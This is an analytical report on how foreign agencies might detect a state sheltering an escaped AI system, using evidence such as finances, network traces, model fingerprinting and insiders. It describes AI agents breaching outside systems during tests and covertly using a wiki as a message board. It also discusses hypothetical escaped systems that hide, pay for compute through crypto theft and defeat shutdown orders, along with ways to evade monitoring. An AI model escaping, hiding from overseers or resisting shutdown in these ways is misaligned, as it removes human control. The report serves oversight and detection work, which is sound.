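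Later measurements do not show the gap closing further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that range for GLM-5.3, using an Epoch AI index. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American test, but it produced no exploits of the most serious kind in 41 attempts, while the leading models averaged 20. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a separate estimate of 5.7 months from the firm Lyptus Research. The methods differ too much to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but the results all suggest a lag of months rather than years.

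A capability limited to a few groups can become widely available within months, as the ability to build complete software exploits did. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Four months later anyone could download GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building exploits, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government center also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

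A new downloadable model can make a jump in capability much weaker evidence of sheltering. Suppose that 40 percent of states sheltering an AI would show a certain jump. If only 5 percent of ordinary states would show it in April, the likelihood ratio is eight. If 32 percent would show it by September because their hackers had downloaded the new model, the ratio falls to 1.25. In both months, the jump would do little to distinguish sheltering from a secret national program with a stolen copy of the same closed model, since the ratio between those two would be about one.

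Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that limiting access to closed models no longer keeps these capabilities from malicious users. The limits may still matter for a few months at a time. One criminal in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. As long as most states also lack access to such models, an attack that requires one is unusual.

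An escaped system could also stay ahead of open-weight models for longer than 4 to 7 months, because it might be more capable than anything its developer had released and might keep improving under its host. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026. If open-weight models do not match those advances, the system's lead would last longer.

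### Weapons programs change more slowly

An AI could design a better missile in days, but the host would still have to obtain materials, machine the parts, and test the result. Those steps take years for most large weapons, and a better design does little to help a host that lacks a suitable alloy or a test range. The main exceptions are weapons that depend heavily on software. Within weeks, the host could install better guidance software on drones it already owns.

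Foreign agencies are good at detecting large weapons tests. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, seismometers record an underground nuclear explosion, and aircraft can collect radioactive particles from one in the open air. But the agencies have often been wrong about when a test would happen or what made it possible.

The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, is the best-known example of a sudden jump in weapons capability. In July the CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. On 3 September an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive particles on a filter. Scientists traced them to an atomic explosion, and President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September.

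Detecting the Soviet test took less than a month, but explaining it took much longer. Some officials, including the defense secretary, at first preferred to believe that a reactor had exploded. Early in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and many people then credited the Soviet success to him. The Soviet bomb was a close copy of an American one, but the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, still earlier than the CIA had thought most likely.

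China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, surprised US analysts because they had underestimated a Chinese enrichment plant. Satellite images in August had shown a test site that was nearly ready, but US intelligence still thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely because it believed China did not have enough material for a bomb. It expected the bomb to use plutonium, but particles from the explosion showed that China had used enriched uranium.

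In both cases the forecast failed because analysts had missed or underestimated something ordinary, such as spies or a factory. An agency that sees an unexpected weapons test should therefore first consider whether its own forecast was wrong. Theft is also a likely cause. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

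Evidence that AI helped design a weapon would not show that a state is sheltering an uncontrolled system either. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists conventional weapons work among the misuse that Anthropic detected, so weapons designers already use commercial models. The agency would also have to establish when the weapon was designed, and it would need evidence other than a test launch to do so. If a missile takes three years to go from design to first flight, and open-weight models stay about seven months behind the leading ones, a model comparable to the one used in the design will have been freely available for more than two years by the time of the test.

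### A host that hides what it can do

A government might gain a new capability and avoid showing it. In the Second World War, Britain read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine and kept this secret until the 1970s. It sometimes sent reconnaissance planes over ships it already knew about from the messages, so that the Germans would think the planes had found them. A host could likewise use its AI for quiet espionage and save its best attacks for a war, because every use of an unknown software flaw risks revealing it to defenders.

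A sheltered AI might also want its host to be cautious, because a spectacular attack would make other countries look for the cause. But a host that needed money would have more reason to act, for example by stealing cryptocurrency.

This makes the absence of a jump weak evidence against sheltering. If 70 percent of hosts held back, seeing no jump would reduce the odds that a state is sheltering a system by less than a third, even if agencies noticed every jump by the rest.

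An agency may have a better chance of noticing improvements in the host's defenses. If it has been spying on the host's networks, methods it has used for years may stop working. This can also have ordinary explanations. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and a software company that fixes a flaw usually fixes it for all its customers, including any in the host state.

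It would be more unusual for a flaw to stop working in one country while the same software remained vulnerable everywhere else. That would mean somebody in the host country had found the flaw and kept it secret from the software's maker. They might have used an AI, or detected the agency's intrusion and worked out the flaw from it.

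## Unusual flows of money

A host has to pay for its AI's hardware, and the AI may bring in some of that money itself. The host's spending goes to server dealers, builders and front companies, often through banks that have to report suspicious payments. The AI's income would come from customers or victims, probably in cryptocurrency, whose transfers are public but do not identify the people behind them.

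### What a facility would cost a small state

Few governments publish what their intelligence services spend, so the table uses an invented small state that spends $200 million a year on intelligence and $20 billion on imports. The facility costs are the Epoch AI averages given earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Servers and networking | Whole site | Servers as a share of the intelligence budget | Servers as a share of imports |
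|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $26 million | $38 million | 13 percent | 0.13 percent |
| 10,000 | $260 million | $380 million | 130 percent | 1.3 percent |

The intelligence service could pay for the smaller facility by postponing other projects, and nobody would notice the purchase in the import bill. The larger facility costs more than the service's annual budget, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as the defense ministry or a state oil company, and more officials would know about it. Its cost would still be only 1.3 percent of imports, roughly the price of one or two large airliners. Buying from smugglers could double the server costs.

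The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* reports that a theft of $6.36 billion in October 2026 was worth nearly 20 percent of North Korea's estimated annual output, which implies an economy of about $32 billion. The larger site would cost about 1.2 percent of that, which is heavy but possible for a government that already pays for nuclear weapons.

Running costs would be harder for foreigners to see. Using 10 megawatts around the clock would cost about $7 million a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the host would pay its own utility in its own currency. Payments for the servers are the most likely to pass through a foreign bank.

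### How banks notice a purchase

Banks in most countries have to report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects and analyzes such reports. The American unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), publishes alerts that describe a scheme and list its red flags. Each alert has a key term for banks to put in their reports, so that investigators can find all the reports on one subject. For example, the term for an alert about Iran's Revolutionary Guard is "FIN-2026-Alert002", according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

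A bank usually knows who paid whom and how much, but not what the money bought. It sees invoices and shipping papers mainly when it finances the trade. FinCEN and the US Commerce Department have asked banks to help look for purchases of controlled goods. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* describes one such request, which was made after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and included a list of goods of special concern.

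The most relevant official list of red flags for AI chips is *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls. The guidance is for chip sellers, but a bank could check some of the same facts. The eleven red flags include a buyer with almost no online presence, delivery to a freight forwarder with no use for so many chips, an unknown installation address, and a data center operator that cannot confirm the site has enough power, cooling and space for the servers.

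Some of the flags would also apply to many honest buyers. One is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, which is true of every AI cloud company founded since then. BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts, which is about the size at which satellite images become reliable. A host with 1,000 H100-equivalents would use far less power than that.

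Several checks on the list concern whether a customer or its parent company has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that BIS announced further controls in November 2026, again to stop diversion to China. A host state not under such an embargo would raise fewer of these flags, even if it bought the same servers.

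*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers, and that governments compare the results with customs data. As a precedent, it cites a bank's report in the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. That case shows that one report can uncover a complicated scheme, but nobody has publicly tested the method on hidden computing. The paper also lists shell companies as a way to evade this monitoring.

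The owners of US shell companies became harder to identify in 2026. In August, FinCEN stopped requiring US companies to report their real owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). It later withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border payments and to cover cryptocurrency, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports. A host that split its purchases among several American front companies would benefit from both decisions.

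### North Korea's income from theft

North Korea is the best-documented case of a state that funds itself partly through cybercrime. Its hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 51 percent more than the year before, according to figures from the tracing firm Chainalysis cited in Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025). TRM Labs, another tracing firm, puts the total at $7.4 billion for 2026 through October and $12.8 billion since 2017 (*North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*). The Straits Times reports that this income could be funding nearly half of the country's banned weapons programs.

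About 86 percent of the 2026 total came from a single theft on 29 October, when hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* attributes about $643 million in thefts to North Korea in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.7 billion in the same period of 2025. With income this erratic, an analyst cannot forecast a normal year, so even a very large windfall is poor evidence that a state has acquired a new capability.

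A large theft also does not require many people. The Straits Times cites experts who think TraderTraitor, the North Korean group blamed for the Binance theft, may have only a dozen or so members. An analyst who knew only the size of the group and the amount stolen might well have suspected that an extraordinary AI was involved.

### Tracing and freezing the money

The largest theft of 2025 took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February. Fortune (2025) reports that the FBI quickly blamed North Korea, and that the theft made up roughly 40 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen that year.

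Most blockchains are public ledgers that show the sending address, receiving address and amount of each transfer. Once investigators know which address received stolen cryptocurrency, they can follow every later transfer and warn exchanges, where thieves try to turn the coins into ordinary money. Thieves try to break the trail by using "mixers", which pool many people's coins, and by swapping coins between blockchains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bybit Theft Drives Record-Breaking $2bn Haul for North Korea* adds that they choose obscure blockchains that tracing firms do not cover well.

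Despite tracing, companies and governments froze only about 3 percent of the money stolen from Bybit. Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти* reports that, according to the tracing firm Elliptic, the hackers laundered 499,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether in ten days, then took months to turn them into cash.

They did much better after the Binance theft, freezing or seizing about 44 percent of the stolen funds. More than half of the stolen funds were in stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency and which their issuers can block. The FBI also published the thieves' addresses within days and asked exchanges to refuse their coins (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

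Freezing the money did not immediately return it to its owners. *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto* (Casiano, 2026) reports that the Justice Department obtained court authorization to seize or restrain $1.2 billion, and on 23 November began proceedings to recover more than $1 billion. CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* explains that a judge normally then decides who has a legitimate claim.

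TRM Labs says that at the end of October the thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins that no issuer can freeze. If they could turn all of it into cash, it would pay for a site of about 63,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's prices, or 37,000 if smugglers charged double for the servers. A host could pay for a large facility with one successful theft, without using its official budget.

Tracing stolen cryptocurrency may not show what it paid for. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, says that the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor usually hands its coins straight to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage (Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). Analysts who follow the coins after that are tracking the launderers' transactions, while North Korea spends its share elsewhere. An agency that traced a theft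 to a state suspected of sheltering an AI system would have the same difficulty showing that the money bought accelerators.

### What an AI might do differently

The thieves laundered the funds from the Binance theft so quickly that some people suspected an AI. By 9 November they had used more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains and made over 65,000 transactions. Elliptic concluded that the evidence pointed to standard automation software. A script can create a wallet every 30 seconds, so speed is as weak a sign of AI in laundering as it is in hacking.

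Experts disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs thinks TraderTraitor's new techniques suggest extensive use of AI. Joshua Saxe, an AI security specialist quoted by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, says North Korea had hackers who could have done it before AI. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that TRM Labs also believes the people behind two large thefts in April used AI to choose targets and design their attacks. In all of these accounts, people were directing the AI.

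Rapid adaptation to an asset freeze would be better evidence here too. An AI could read the announcement, work out which services were still open and reroute the remaining money within minutes, although a well-staffed criminal group might be able to do the same.

The best clue might be what the money buys. Human thieves who steal cryptocurrency eventually want cash, so they need exchanges, brokers or launderers. An AI paying to keep itself running would mainly need computing, and could send cryptocurrency directly to any cloud provider that accepted it. A company it used as a front might have steady income and large computing bills but pay no wages. A few honest businesses also fit this pattern, including some one-person software firms and cryptocurrency miners, but far more honest businesses make payments through shell companies.

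An AI agent can easily move cryptocurrency, because anyone with a wallet's secret key can sign a transfer without having to identify themselves to a bank. Earning money without help is harder. In one of the best-known tests, in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, people did the physical work, and the shop lost money.

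Another test involved smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic reported that AI agents had searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts in a simulation. The agents found two previously unknown flaws that would have yielded about $3,700. Running one of the models cost about $3,500, so it barely covered its costs, and it did not have to launder the money. Models have improved much since then, so these results are probably a poor guide to what an escaped system could earn in late 2026.

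A single copy of the system would not need to earn much. TRM Labs counted 207 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, with a median loss of about $219,000. At the minimum rental price given earlier, $150,000 a year for 16 accelerators, one theft of that size would cover almost a year and a half. Renting 1,000 accelerators would take at least 43 such thefts a year, about a tenth of the current worldwide rate. Investigators might notice a pattern across that many thefts, but they would have little reason to single out an isolated one.

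Many small thefts also go uncounted. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites an independent researcher's list of 263 North Korean thefts since 2016, while TRM Labs counts 100 since 2017. According to the report, mainstream reporting leaves out hundreds of smaller thefts from individuals and small projects. An AI that stole only what it needed could go unnoticed among them for a long time.

### Sanctions evasion, corruption and ordinary crime

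The states that agencies would watch most closely already move money in secret. Iran's Revolutionary Guard, for example, uses the banking system indirectly. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s IRGC Alert*, exchange houses in Iran control front companies in other countries, and those companies hold the bank accounts. The Guard can sell oil and buy weapons through these accounts without the money returning to Iran. A state sheltering an AI system could pay for servers the same way, perhaps through the same companies.

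Corruption can produce financial records similar to those of a state sheltering an uncontrolled AI system. An official who steals from a public contract may overpay a supplier that his relatives own and move the profit abroad through a shell company. If the contract is for a national data center, the payments could look like a disguised purchase of AI chips, even though the official was only stealing money.

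Criminals and governments also use the same launderers and exchanges. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that FinCEN describes Chinese networks as professional launderers for drug cartels, and Barnhart says North Korea relies on Chinese launderers too. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found money from fentanyl traffickers at one large exchange and, at another, an account belonging to a launderer for North Korea's weapons program.

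Ordinary crime moves much more money than a facility would cost. FinCEN linked about $12.7 billion that passed through the US financial system between September 2023 and December 2025 to suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s $13 Billion Scam Center Alert*. That is about $15 million a day. Servers for 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost less than two days' worth of that money, and servers for 10,000 would cost about 17 days' worth.

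In a heavily sanctioned or corrupt state, hidden payments are about as likely without a sheltered AI as with one, so they are very weak evidence of sheltering. They would be more unusual in a small country with clean public accounts and no sanctions to evade. But such a country would have less need for secrecy, and foreign agencies would probably be watching its payments less closely.

Payments justify suspicion mainly when they are clearly for computing. If a front company with links to a ministry paid a server dealer $26 million and had no data center or customers, an agency would have good reason to ask where the servers went. If an AI rents its machines abroad, payments to cloud providers may be the first visible sign. But such payments would fit a secret national program or a smuggler's resale just as well. A payment for servers and a customs record of the same servers would also not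 count as separate evidence, because both describe one purchase.

Most other unusual payments can only support a suspicion that began with other evidence. At Al Kibar, US officials thought North Korea was working for cash, but their case depended on contacts between people and on photographs. Financial records are more useful once an agency has a building, a company or a person to investigate. Banks keep them for years, so investigators can find out who paid for the site, when the payments began and which other companies shared the accounts.

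## Signs that separate a sheltered AI from a secret national program

Chip purchases, a large data center, better hackers and hidden payments may suggest that a government is secretly running a powerful AI system, but they do not show where the system came from or whether the government controls it. An agency would have to establish both to tell a sheltered AI from a secret national program.

### Three states that look the same from outside

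Three hypothetical governments each have a guarded data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents, servers bought through front companies, and hackers who have recently become far more capable. The first government trained its own model. The second stole the weights of a foreign company's model and runs a copy that follows orders. The third took in a system that escaped from the same company, and its officials can ask the system for help but cannot make it obey.

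Satellite images, customs records and bank transfers could look the same whether a country built its own model, stole one, or is sheltering one it doesn't control. Evidence that the model came from abroad would make the first case unlikely, but it would fit both of the others. Only evidence about whether the model obeys the government could distinguish those two.

### Warning signs for loss of control

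An agency might start with the indicators that researchers already use for loss of control. A framework by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven. The last column of the table is inferred from the indicators' definitions.

| Indicator | Behavior | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate | The system's reasoning and test results |
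| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing operators to get around controls | Conversations with users and operators |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | The system's answers, checked against the facts |
| Self-preserving behavior | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Logs of attempts to stop or change it |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Getting access, permissions or human help beyond its limits | Account and network logs |
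| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations | Differences between training and later use |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually losing its alignment after release | Records of its behavior over time |

The framework also has warning levels, starting at Level 0, where nobody has observed any of the indicators. At Level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the controls have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work, and large-scale harm is occurring with few ways to contain it.

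All seven indicators describe the behavior of an AI system rather than a government, so a foreign agency could not use them directly. For example, if a system recruited a government to host it, the developer might detect unauthorized resource acquisition from a message the system sent, but the agency would have to find the official who received it.

The levels do not fit sheltering well either. A sheltered system that quietly advised its host could be beyond anyone's control without causing the large-scale harm of Level 5. The indicators are also too common to identify an escaped system because, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven have already appeared in experiments, research and deployed products.

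### A developer's report of a theft or an escape

A developer is the most likely to know that it has lost a system, because it has logs of its own machines. It could report that someone had copied the weights or that the system had copied itself. Without such a report, an agency that suspects sheltering has to assume that a developer lost a system and either did not notice or did not tell anyone.

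No full escape is known, so the evidence on how quickly developers would notice one comes from lesser incidents, in which AI agents got into outside systems during training or testing.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models at three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
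| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | 11 May to 22 June | Apparently by 22 June | June, but as spam | Early September |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack first. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and that OpenAI asked whether it was itself affected. OpenAI's technical report says the company detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said the FBI already knew of the attack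 when OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI could have noticed sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

The Australian government took much longer to learn about the Medicare breach. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of the public health insurance program on 19 June. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, and staff found the message the next day, 12 weeks after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)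 quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining about the delay. He also said investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the agent.

Anthropic found its own cases only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three breaches, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two affected organizations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic says no model copied itself out in any of these incidents.

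These cases suggest that the lack of a developer's report means little in the first few months. Where the dates are clear, developers took between about a week and three months to recognize the breach. The table omits breaches that nobody has found, and an escaped system trying to stay hidden would probably be harder to notice than these breaches were.

A developer that knows about an incident may keep it quiet. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had used the German wiki as a message board until Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report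 about the wiki but would not say when. A government may therefore learn of an escape through a confidential report that foreign agencies never see.

An agency with a specific suspicion could ask developers to search their records. Anthropic's review suggests that such a search can be fast once someone has a reason to start it.

A developer might also report missing weights when the suspected state had done nothing wrong. An employee might have taken them to a competitor, or criminals might have stolen them to sell. The developer might have mistaken a planned transfer between its own data centers for a theft. The developer would also have a reason to describe an escape as a theft, because being robbed by a foreign spy agency is less embarrassing than losing control of its own product.

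### Network traces from the system to the state

An escaping system has to send its weights somewhere. The weights of the trillion-parameter model considered earlier take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which would take a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. The developer's network equipment might record the transfer and its destination. Investigators could then ask the receiving server's owner who had rented it and where the data went next.

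The July attack shows that such tracing can work but may need records from both ends. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI realized that the attacker was its own system. If a host state controlled the records at the receiving end, an agency would have to spy on that state's networks to make the same comparison.

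Outsiders traced the agents on the German wiki without help from OpenAI. They used a language model to simulate the agents' behavior and predict which websites the agents might use, according to Inc. Russia. An agency could do something similar with an escaped system if the developer still had a copy, by running the copy in a sealed test and observing which cloud companies or governments it tried to contact. This would only produce leads, though. After the researchers found the wiki, other volunteers kept finding more sites with traces of agents, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes.

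A trace that leads to a country does not prove that its government is involved. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July its agents took over four accounts on outside services, using one as a relay and another to store data. Anyone following the traffic would have reached the accounts' innocent owners first. An escaped system could also pass through a country's servers to make that country's government look responsible.

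Even traffic to a government computer may occur without the government's knowledge. The agent in the Medicare portal created a small test file on an Australian government server, and the government did not find out for almost three months. An agency that had seen only the connection might have suspected Australia, the victim, of working with the agent.

A link that lasted for months, using accounts that government staff maintained, would be much better evidence of a relationship between the state and the AI. But a state that stole the weights for its own program could produce the same kind of link, because its officers would also have to move the weights from the developer to a computer in their own country.

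### Output that matches a known model

AI models have recognizable habits in how they write and program. If an agency obtained enough of a suspected system's output, such as code from its attacks or its reports to ministers, it could compare that output with samples from known models. A developer could run a stronger test by using its model's weights to calculate how likely the model was to produce each successive word.

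Evidence suggests that models can be told apart by their writing. In 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was correct about 97 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guesses. Many of the differences remained after another model had rewritten or translated the text.

An agency would face a harder problem, because the classifier only had to choose among five known chatbots and would have attributed a sixth model's text to one of them. A builder's unfamiliar model could therefore produce a false match unless the test also allowed the answer "none of these".

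A match can also have ordinary explanations. The state's hackers might be using the developer's commercial service, as GTG-1002 did. Or the builder might have trained its model on another model's output, which can pass on that model's habits along with its knowledge. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT after its release in December 2024, probably because its training data contained ChatGPT's output.

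Agents can also use names that reveal their origin. About half the accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI. But anyone can register such a name, so the researchers also relied on visits from internet addresses tied to OpenAI.

A match between captured text and a model's writing would be most informative if the model had never been available outside its developer. One example is the prototype mainly responsible for the July attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. If captured text closely matched such a model's writing, and the developer's logs showed that its own copies had not written the text, the most likely source would be a stolen or escaped copy.

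Developers could make a model easier to identify by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question. But the agency would need a way to ask the question, and a thief or the system itself could remove the answer through further training. A piece of the weights file, obtained from an insider, would be better evidence, because the developer could match the numbers exactly to its own copy if nobody had retrained the model.

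None of these tests can distinguish a thief from a host, because both run the same model.

### Capability without researchers or a training cluster

A state that builds its own advanced AI normally leaves evidence of the work. Its researchers publish papers or suddenly stop publishing, its early models fail, and its AI chips run for months before the finished model is useful. A government that uses a leading model without any of this evidence has probably obtained it from elsewhere.

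Pakistan's nuclear program is a precedent for a capability that appears without the usual years of development. In the 1970s, Pakistan developed enrichment centrifuges much faster than a country starting from nothing could have expected to, and that speed was a clue that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken designs from his work in the Netherlands.

The strength of this clue depends on how well the agency monitors research. If the agency would detect the history of a builder's model 80 percent of the time, finding no history is five times as likely for a thief or a host as for a builder. If it would detect only half of such programs, finding no history is only twice as likely. Foreign agencies missed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment work for nine years, so the lower detection rate may be more realistic for a government that hides its scientists well.

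The main innocent explanation is that the government downloaded an open-weight model, so the sign is useful only during the months before such models catch up. The government could also have trained its own model on rented machines abroad, or secretly bought access from a friendly country.

If the system kept improving after it arrived, a small research staff would be only slight evidence that the state was sheltering an uncontrolled AI rather than running a stolen model, because a stolen model under the state's control could also do much of the research.

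### Secrecy toward the government's own experts

A government with a national AI program has good reasons to involve its cyber agency and its best laboratories, which can test, protect and use the model. A government sheltering an uncontrolled AI might keep them away, because specialists would soon ask who was in control, and some might try to shut the system down or warn another country. The system might even refuse to help unless they were excluded.

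No AI case shows whether officials' ignorance of a project is a reliable sign that a state is sheltering an uncontrolled AI. The history of weapons programs suggests that this sign would often mislead, because governments routinely hide secret projects from their own officials. Harry Truman, for example, learned the details of the American atomic bomb project only after he became president in April 1945, even though the government had full control of the project while he was vice president.

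Ordinary delays can also leave technical bodies uninformed. After OpenAI emailed the Australian agency about the Medicare breach, the news took nine days to reach the country's AI Safety Institute, its National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office, according to Information Age. A foreign agency that intercepted those institutions' messages during that time might have concluded that the government was hiding the breach from them.

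A more specific sign would be that experts assigned to the site were barred from work their jobs required. The national cyber agency might have to guard a data center without being allowed to inspect its traffic. Technicians might be allowed to replace broken parts but not to restart a server or copy a disk. However, a state that had stolen the model might impose the same rules if it feared that its own staff would steal it again.

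### Whistleblowers and defectors

People inside a project can report what satellites can't detect, such as who gives the orders. A defector helped expose Iraq's enrichment program, and sources inside the Khan network helped expose Libya's. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the Sunday Times dozens of photographs from inside the site, which let outside scientists check his account.

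Insiders at AI companies have also talked to the press. Nolan reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the German wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence among six ways to verify an AI agreement. They consider these three methods, which all rely on people, more ready for use than most of the technical methods, but rate their effectiveness as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

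A site with few staff is much less likely to leak than one with many. If each member of the operating staff independently had a 2 percent chance of talking to a foreign agency in a given year, a site with 200 staff would have a 98 percent chance of at least one leak that year, while a site with ten would have an 18 percent chance. By the earlier estimates, ten people could run 1,000 H100-equivalents. Both leak figures may be too high, because a government can vet all the employees and threaten their families, so their chances of talking are not independent.

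Insiders can also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The US government used his account in its case for invading Iraq in 2003, and he admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. A defector who wanted asylum or money might similarly invent a story about a sheltered AI, especially if many people already feared one.

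Honest witnesses may misunderstand what they saw. A technician who received all his instructions from an AI might think it was running the site, even if his managers had given it that job and could take it away at any time. An agency should therefore ask for documents as well as impressions. A record of a shutdown order that the system defeated would be more useful than a technician's opinion about who was in charge.

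### Telling a thief from a host

A government secretly running a stolen AI system can stop it, while a government sheltering an uncontrolled one cannot. The best time to look for a difference is therefore when the government wants the system's attacks to stop, such as after it agrees to a ceasefire or promises another country that it will end a hacking campaign. If it controls the system, the attacks should end soon after the order. If it is sheltering the system, the attacks might continue, or officials might ask for more time because they have to persuade the system first.

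The German wiki is a small example of outsiders learning about control in this way. In June, its administrator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Inc. Russia, so he clearly could not stop them. The activity collapsed a day after OpenAI employees found out about it, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably intervened. They could see only what the agents had written on the wiki, and they said the agents' internal reasoning would have revealed much more about the agents' motives.

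Attacks may continue after a government promises to stop them for reasons other than an uncontrolled AI. The government may have lied, some officers may have ignored the order, or malware may have been running on a schedule. Suppose that attacks would continue in 30 percent of host cases and 10 percent of thief cases. Continued attacks would then be three times as likely with a host as with a thief, but an analyst who had considered a thief 20 times as likely as a host would still consider it almost seven times as likely. If the attacks stopped, the analyst would learn even less, because the host's system might have agreed to stop.

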